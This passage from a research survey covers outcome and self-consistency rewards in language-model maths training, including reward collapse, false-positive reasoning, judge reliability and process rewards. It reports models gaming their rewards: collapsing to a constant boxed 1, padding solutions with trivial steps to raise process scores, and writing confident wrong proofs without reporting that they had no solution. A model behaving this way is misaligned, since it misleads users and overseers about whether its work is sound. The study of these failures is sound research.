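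Pass@k results also fit sharpening. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with EMPO or GRPO scored higher than the base model at small k on two mathematics benchmarks, but the base model matched or overtook them at large k. A higher pass@k at large k on new open-ended questions would be evidence of more than sharpening, provided the prompt and token limit let the starting model finish its answers. Correct answers to questions that the starting model had failed in thousands of attempts would be stronger evidence. A better majority vote after training isn't enough, because having fewer unfinished outputs would also improve the vote.

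### Collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the majority reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on larger training sets, with 32 outputs per question, and tested it on separate questions. On 12,000 MATH problems and on 919 old AIME problems, the trained model's peak accuracy was about twice the base model's and matched that of training with reference answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with reference answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The peak was 75% of the final accuracy from training with reference answers.

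The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with incoherent text followed by a boxed 1. It would have answered 1 to the cafeteria problem too and earned full reward, because all its outputs agreed. Always giving the same answer is an optimal solution to the training objective. Training on MATH also collapsed when it continued for more than two passes through the data.

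He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of outputs, and nearly every setting eventually lowered accuracy. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The type of failure depended on the reward:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole output led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers the product.
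- Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B, when rewarded only for low-entropy output, soon wrote the same character whatever the prompt. Prabhudesai and colleagues did not see this failure, possibly because their models had already been trained to follow instructions. They still warn that an overconfident model could fail badly.

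With the number of steps fixed at 600, He and colleagues saw collapse when training on 512 or more questions, but not on 32 or 128. This probably explains why TTRL looked stable on benchmarks with 30 to 500 questions. On a small set, the model can settle on one answer per question, after which all the outputs agree and the gradient vanishes. On a large set, there are still questions on which the outputs disagree, so a shortcut that works for all of them, such as always answering 1, increases the reward more.

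The time to collapse also varied by model. In a deliberately aggressive test of seven models, the share of correct rewards fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer gained more from ordinary training with reference answers. He and colleagues propose the test as a way to choose a base model with little compute, though seven models from three families are a small sample.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. Stopping training early worked well when they had a small labelled validation set. Fixing the labels to the base model's votes also kept training stable, because answering 1 to everything no longer earned a reward. Training only on the third of DAPO with the strongest initial agreement prevented collapse for three passes through the data and needed no reference answers.

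Another option is to keep the answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove in a simplified model that a term treating all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so it can keep the correct 40 in the sample but can't make it more probable than 42. They calculate that a bonus on rare answers must have a strength above 1/log(G − 1) in groups of G outputs, or about 0.51 for eight outputs. This threshold applies if the program adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Adding it afterwards requires a bonus two to three times as strong. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse and raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1.

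Adding more outputs to the vote doesn't remove the limit either, because the vote converges on the model's most probable answer even if that answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* for questions with two possible answers, where the chance that the vote misses the model's most probable answer falls exponentially with the number of outputs.

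Correcting a wrong majority requires another source of information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers before the vote, so a common wrong answer can be outvoted. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes collapse to a reward from the current model's own view of a single question, and adds supervision from other views. He and colleagues had models check their own solutions to Countdown puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200 and then recovered, while true accuracy kept rising. With an instruction-trained model, accuracy rose from just above 60% to over 80%.

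### What happens to the traces

A reward on answers alone could in principle leave the traces almost as varied as before. Suppose the eight answers in the earlier example come from eight equally likely traces. Trace entropy is 3 bits, of which 1.30 are answer entropy. In the limit that He and colleagues derive, only the five traces ending in 42 remain, still equally likely, so answer entropy falls to 0 and trace entropy falls to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In long traces, the choice of answer accounts for very little of the entropy, so the proportional loss is tiny.

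In practice, the traces changed much more. A study by He and colleagues found that token entropy fell faster with the majority reward than with reference answers. In TTRL's tests on MATH-500, outputs became 44% to 73% shorter across the five difficulty levels. Small groups and repeated updates can favour traces that are already common, as they do when training uses reference answers.

After the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, token entropy was very high. The model always answered with a boxed 1, and the text before it was close to random. The reward depends only on the answer, so near-random text can earn the same reward as careful reasoning. Token entropy and length don't show how many different methods a model still uses. Measuring that would require counting the strategies in its traces, as Fu and colleagues did for VEPO.

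## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

An outcome reward gives full credit to any output whose final answer matches the reference, even if the reasoning doesn't support that answer. Researchers call an output with a correct but unsupported answer a false positive. The grading program has read and compared the answer correctly, which it fails to do in a parser error, so only someone who reads the steps can find the fault.

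### How faulty steps can lead to the right answer

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives an example in which Jo, who reads at a steady pace, is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The problem asks how many more hours she needs to finish. A model correctly found that 120 pages remained, then wrote that she had read 60 − 90 = −30 pages in the past hour, and finished with the correct answer, 120 / 30 = 4 hours. The subtraction is backwards, and the model dropped the minus sign without explanation. If it had kept the sign, its answer would have been −4. Two errors can also cancel. In the cafeteria problem, a model would still reach the correct answer of 9 if it wrote 23 − 20 = 4 and then 4 + 6 = 9.

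Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted false positives into six types in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on outcome rewards and had it answer 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks, four times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed an initial list of types, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then classified the solutions.

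| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0, when x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and declaring a rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after several confused steps | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one is | 18 |
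| Irrelevant errors | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Cancelling digits is a more serious fault than dividing by x. One extra line would repair the division, but cancelling digits gives the wrong result for almost any other fraction.

A model can also reach a correct answer by guessing when only a few answers are plausible. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of which is counterfeit. The problem is to find the smallest number of weighings that will identify the counterfeit. The model began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins and drew conclusions from which side was heavier, although the sides wouldn't balance even if all the coins were genuine. It still gave the correct answer, 2, which is one of the few plausible answers.

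### Where miracle steps come from

A miracle step is one where the correct result appears without a valid derivation. In one example from Mang and colleagues, a model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and then wrote the correct value, x = 73, on the next line.

Mang and colleagues made their model answer without any reasoning and searched for its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other false positives. The researchers think the model probably memorised some of the answers before this training and uses them when a derivation fails.

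The experiment gives stronger evidence that the model has a shortcut than that the shortcut relies on memory. For a problem whose answer was 809, the list also included 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024, and the neighbouring numbers 807, 808 and 810. The model seems to be making informed guesses, at least in part. The researchers acknowledge that the link to memorisation is only a correlation. An outcome reward reinforces the shortcut whether the model is remembering or guessing.

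### How common false positives are

Estimates range from 7% of correct answers to half of them.

| Study | Correct solutions examined | Judge | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 117 by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Graduate students | 50.4% |
| Mang and colleagues | 403 by the outcome-trained 4B model | Human annotators | about 38% |
| Ye and colleagues | Those among 2,000 outputs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Claude | 26.3% |
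| Ye and colleagues | Test outputs of the same model after GRPO | Claude | 8% |
| Wu and colleagues | 674,000 entries in a dataset of DeepSeek-R1 outputs | A trained verifier, with 50 cases checked by people | at least 7.0% |

The highest figure comes from *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used 146 competition problems with definite answers. The two models answered 117 correctly, but the annotators found sound reasoning in only 58 of those solutions. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. The annotators required every step to follow from the ones before it, as in a proof, although the problems required only a final answer. The solutions also averaged about five steps, so the annotators were evidently reading write-ups, which can omit justifications that were present in the full traces.

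The lowest figure comes from *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), whose verifier flagged 8% of the entries. People checked 50 of the flags and agreed with 44. Nobody checked a sample of the unflagged entries, so the true share could be higher.

Much of the variation in false-positive rates probably comes from difficulty. Suppose a share s of a model's traces are sound and always give the right answer, while unsound traces are right 2% of the time. On an easy question with s = 90%, only about 0.2% of correct answers are false positives, meaning they come from unsound traces. On a hard question with s = 1%, the share is 0.0198 / 0.0298, or about 66%. A model can therefore produce few false positives on school problems and many on olympiad problems, even if its unsound traces are right equally often on both.

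Stronger models also reach correct answers by faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions for which every correct answer they had sampled from their small model rested on flawed reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, four of them with flawed reasoning. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with flawed reasoning, though its replies were so brief that the annotators sometimes couldn't tell how it had reached the answer. Because the questions were selected this way, these rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

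### How far to trust a judge

Few researchers can afford to pay people to read thousands of solutions, so most use a language model to judge them. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with their annotators on about 860 correct answers. Gemini rejected 295 of the 304 solutions that the annotators considered flawed, but also 93 of the 555 that they considered sound. About a quarter of its rejections were therefore of solutions the annotators had accepted, though the paper describes the false accusations as very few. Some of the 93 may contain errors that the annotators overlooked.

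Guo and colleagues tested whether a judge does better when it examines one step at a time. Their program splits a solution into steps, gives the judge each step with the problem and the surrounding steps, and rejects the whole solution if any step fails. They also gave the judge a list of common error types. The table shows each judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall in finding flawed solutions.

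| Judge | Whole solution | Step by step | Whole solution, with error list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

The list of errors helped more than the division into steps. These scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the solutions were flawed. A judge that rejected every solution would have an F1 of about 75 on the 146 problems with definite answers, and 100 on the IMO problems among them. Checking more steps also creates more chances to reject a sound solution. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will accept 90% of sound five-step solutions but only 36% of sound 50-step solutions.

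Faults may also become harder to find as models improve. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as judges and found that the judges detected weak models' errors more easily than strong models' errors. The errors in that study were wrong final answers, so the result may not apply to faulty steps behind correct answers.

### Errors that the model abandons

Suppose a model working on the cafeteria problem writes 23 + 20 = 43, rereads the question, and then correctly writes 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Mang and colleagues tell their judge to ignore errors that the model corrects. This seems right for deciding whether the reasoning supports the answer, since the final derivation doesn't depend on 43. The error would matter in a study of how efficiently the model works.

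An uncorrected error in a side calculation is a less obvious case of faulty reasoning. One model in the same study derived its answer correctly, then made an arithmetic slip while checking it. The judge still counted the solution as a false positive. A fairer rule would count an error only if the answer depends on it, but the judge would then have to work out which steps the answer depends on.

Wu and colleagues' outcome-based process verifier, OPV, removes abandoned attempts before checking the reasoning. One model summarises the trace as a short series of steps, keeping only those that contribute to the answer, and a second model looks for the first wrong step in the summary. Checking the summary takes less work than checking the full trace, for people as well as models. The researchers collected more than 40,000 expert annotations to train the verifier. On their own test set, it had an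 F1 of 83.1, compared with 76.3 for Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview.

The method depends on an accurate summary. In two of the 50 flagged cases that people checked, the solution was correct but the summary had introduced a gap. A summary could also hide a gap by adding a justification that the trace never contained.

### CoT-pass@k

False positives distort pass@k more as k grows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the study that began the dispute over whether training extends a base model's reach, acknowledges this problem. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure. If d of n outputs have both a correct answer and reasoning that a judge approves, then

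CoT-pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

In the earlier example, two of eight outputs gave the correct answer, 42, and pass@4 was 0.79. If one of those two has faulty reasoning, then d = 1 and CoT-pass@4 is 1 − 35/70 = 0.50.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. On pass@k, which checks only final answers, the base model caught up with the trained one as k grew. On CoT-pass@k, which also requires correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. This suggests that many of the base model's correct answers at high k came from faulty reasoning. The difference was less clear on easier benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each solution three times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

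In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (September 2026), Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested that judge and two larger ones on solutions with deliberate errors. They took 720 solutions with correct final answers from two small Qwen3.5 models and edited copies of each. The table shows how often each judge approved the reasoning.

| Edit | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
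| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The answer changed to the same wrong number throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no detectable difference to any judge's approval. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered approval by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges rejected most wrong final answers, but they accepted more of them when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning. That edit makes more of the mathematics wrong, so a judge that checked the steps should have accepted fewer. These two judges seem mainly to check whether the reasoning and the answer agree.

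The result for single numbers probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the researchers didn't check whether later steps used each altered number. In a long trace, some of the changes may have been in side calculations or abandoned attempts.

CoT-pass@k also adds little to pass@k for newer models. With 64 outputs, the two measures differed by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but 4.1 points for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The newer models may reason more soundly, or they may write flawed solutions that look more convincing. A judge that misses altered steps can't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the remaining difference arises because judges sometimes run out of tokens before giving a verdict, and a missing verdict can't count as an approval.

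Even a fairly accurate judge becomes unreliable at large k. Gemini approved nine of 304 flawed solutions, or 3%. If a model gives 50 flawed solutions to one question, all with the right answer, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 78%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes another stricter measure, Cover@τ, which requires no judge. It is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's outputs are correct. Random guessing among four options will usually fail at τ = 0.5, however many outputs the model writes. But a model that recalls the answer every time passes even at τ = 1, so Cover@τ excludes lucky guesses and still admits many miracle steps.

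### Why outcome rewards can still improve reasoning

Training on answers alone should discourage unsound reasoning on average, because unsound reasoning usually leads to wrong answers. Wen and colleagues prove a version of this for GRPO. Suppose half of a model's traces on a question are sound. Sound traces give the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones 30%. The average reward is then 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Sound traces have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.6)/0.49 ≈ +0.61, and unsound ones −0.61.

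Ye and colleagues found that flawed solutions fell from 26.3% before training to 8% after GRPO, which fits this account, although the two figures come from different sets of questions. The proof assumes that sound traces reach the correct answer more often than flawed ones, which may not be true if the model can recall the answer. If traces with a miracle step reach the correct answer as often as careful derivations, both have the same average advantage, and training does not favor the derivations.

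### Rewards for the steps

A process reward scores the reasoning steps directly. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using school word problems. Feedback on answers alone reduced wrong answers about as well, but getting sound steps required feedback that judged the steps or imitated such judgments. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people label individual steps and trained a process reward model on the labels. This model was better at picking the best of several solutions than one trained only on whether final answers were correct.

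Human labels are expensive, so later researchers often estimated a step's value by sampling new continuations from it. Like outcome rewards, this estimate can give a wrong step full marks if the model always recovers from the error or reaches the answer by a shortcut.

Adding process scores to the outcome reward can also backfire. If the reward uses the average score per step, a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 averages 0.75, but adding six trivial steps that each score 1.0 raises the average to 0.9 without fixing the low-scoring step. Ye and colleagues saw a similar effect in training. Outputs filled up with long, repetitive steps, and accuracy fell below that of GRPO alone.

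Their own method, PROF, uses the process scores only to choose training examples. The model generates more outputs than training will use. A program then ranks the correct ones by their average step score and discards the lowest, keeping the numbers of correct and wrong outputs as balanced as possible. GRPO trains on the remaining outputs with ordinary outcome rewards. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks, using the better of two versions of PROF for each model.

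| Starting model | GRPO | Blended rewards | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 |

PROF also improved the reasoning. On questions that both 7-billion-parameter models answered correctly, resampling from each step reached the right answer 9.2% to 37.4% more often with PROF than with GRPO, depending on the benchmark. A wrong step can still get a perfect score on this measure, but Claude also found flaws in fewer of PROF's correct answers (6%, compared with 8% for GRPO). The filter is only moderately selective. When it discarded half of the base model's correct outputs, it removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% expected from random selection. By these figures, the flawed share of correct outputs would fall from 26% to about 18% after filtering.

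Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward entirely with scores from a 4-billion-parameter model. This model learned to grade solutions from 0 to 10 against a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each training problem. Training on these scores raised the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one approved solution in 1,024 attempts from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

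Gemini both wrote the marking schemes and judged these results, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy Gemini. Human annotators found a smaller improvement, with flaws in about 38% of the outcome-trained model's correct answers and 33% of those from the model trained with marking schemes. The second model answered more questions correctly, and if the extra ones were harder, this comparison understates its progress. The marking-scheme scores were also imperfect, since 17.6% of the solutions with full marks were false positives.

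A process verifier can also help choose between finished answers. Wu and colleagues checked each output several times with the verifier OPV and weighted its vote by how often it passed. With 64 outputs and 64 checks of each, this raised a distilled 32-billion-parameter model to 73.3% on AIME 2025, 6.7 points above unweighted voting. The gain is larger than most confidence weights achieve, but the benchmark has only 30 problems and this much checking takes a lot of compute.

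### When the argument is the output

A proof task has no short answer to extract, because the question already contains the statement to prove. The grader therefore has to judge the argument, and a proof that reaches the required conclusion by an invalid step is wrong.

Polished writing can make such errors hard to see. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examines a test in which mathematicians posed ten unpublished questions from their own research. The best systems available at the time failed nearly all of them, producing long, well-formatted proofs that were wrong in substance instead of reporting that they had no solution. AI has since become much better at research mathematics, but a human or model judge still has to read an informal proof closely to find such errors.

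A formal proof can be checked without trusting a judge's reading of it. In Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, every step must follow from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. To cancel x from both sides of an equation, for example, the author must prove that x isn't zero. Testing three cases can't establish a rule for all n, and Lean rejects miracle steps, which jump to the right result without a valid derivation. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

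*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) reports that computer checks also confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines.

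These checks cover every step of the submitted proofs but none of the text that Claude wrote while looking for them. That text could contain false starts, lucky guesses or wrong calculations, and the proof would still be valid. A proof with one invalid line would fail even if the reasoning in that text were sound.
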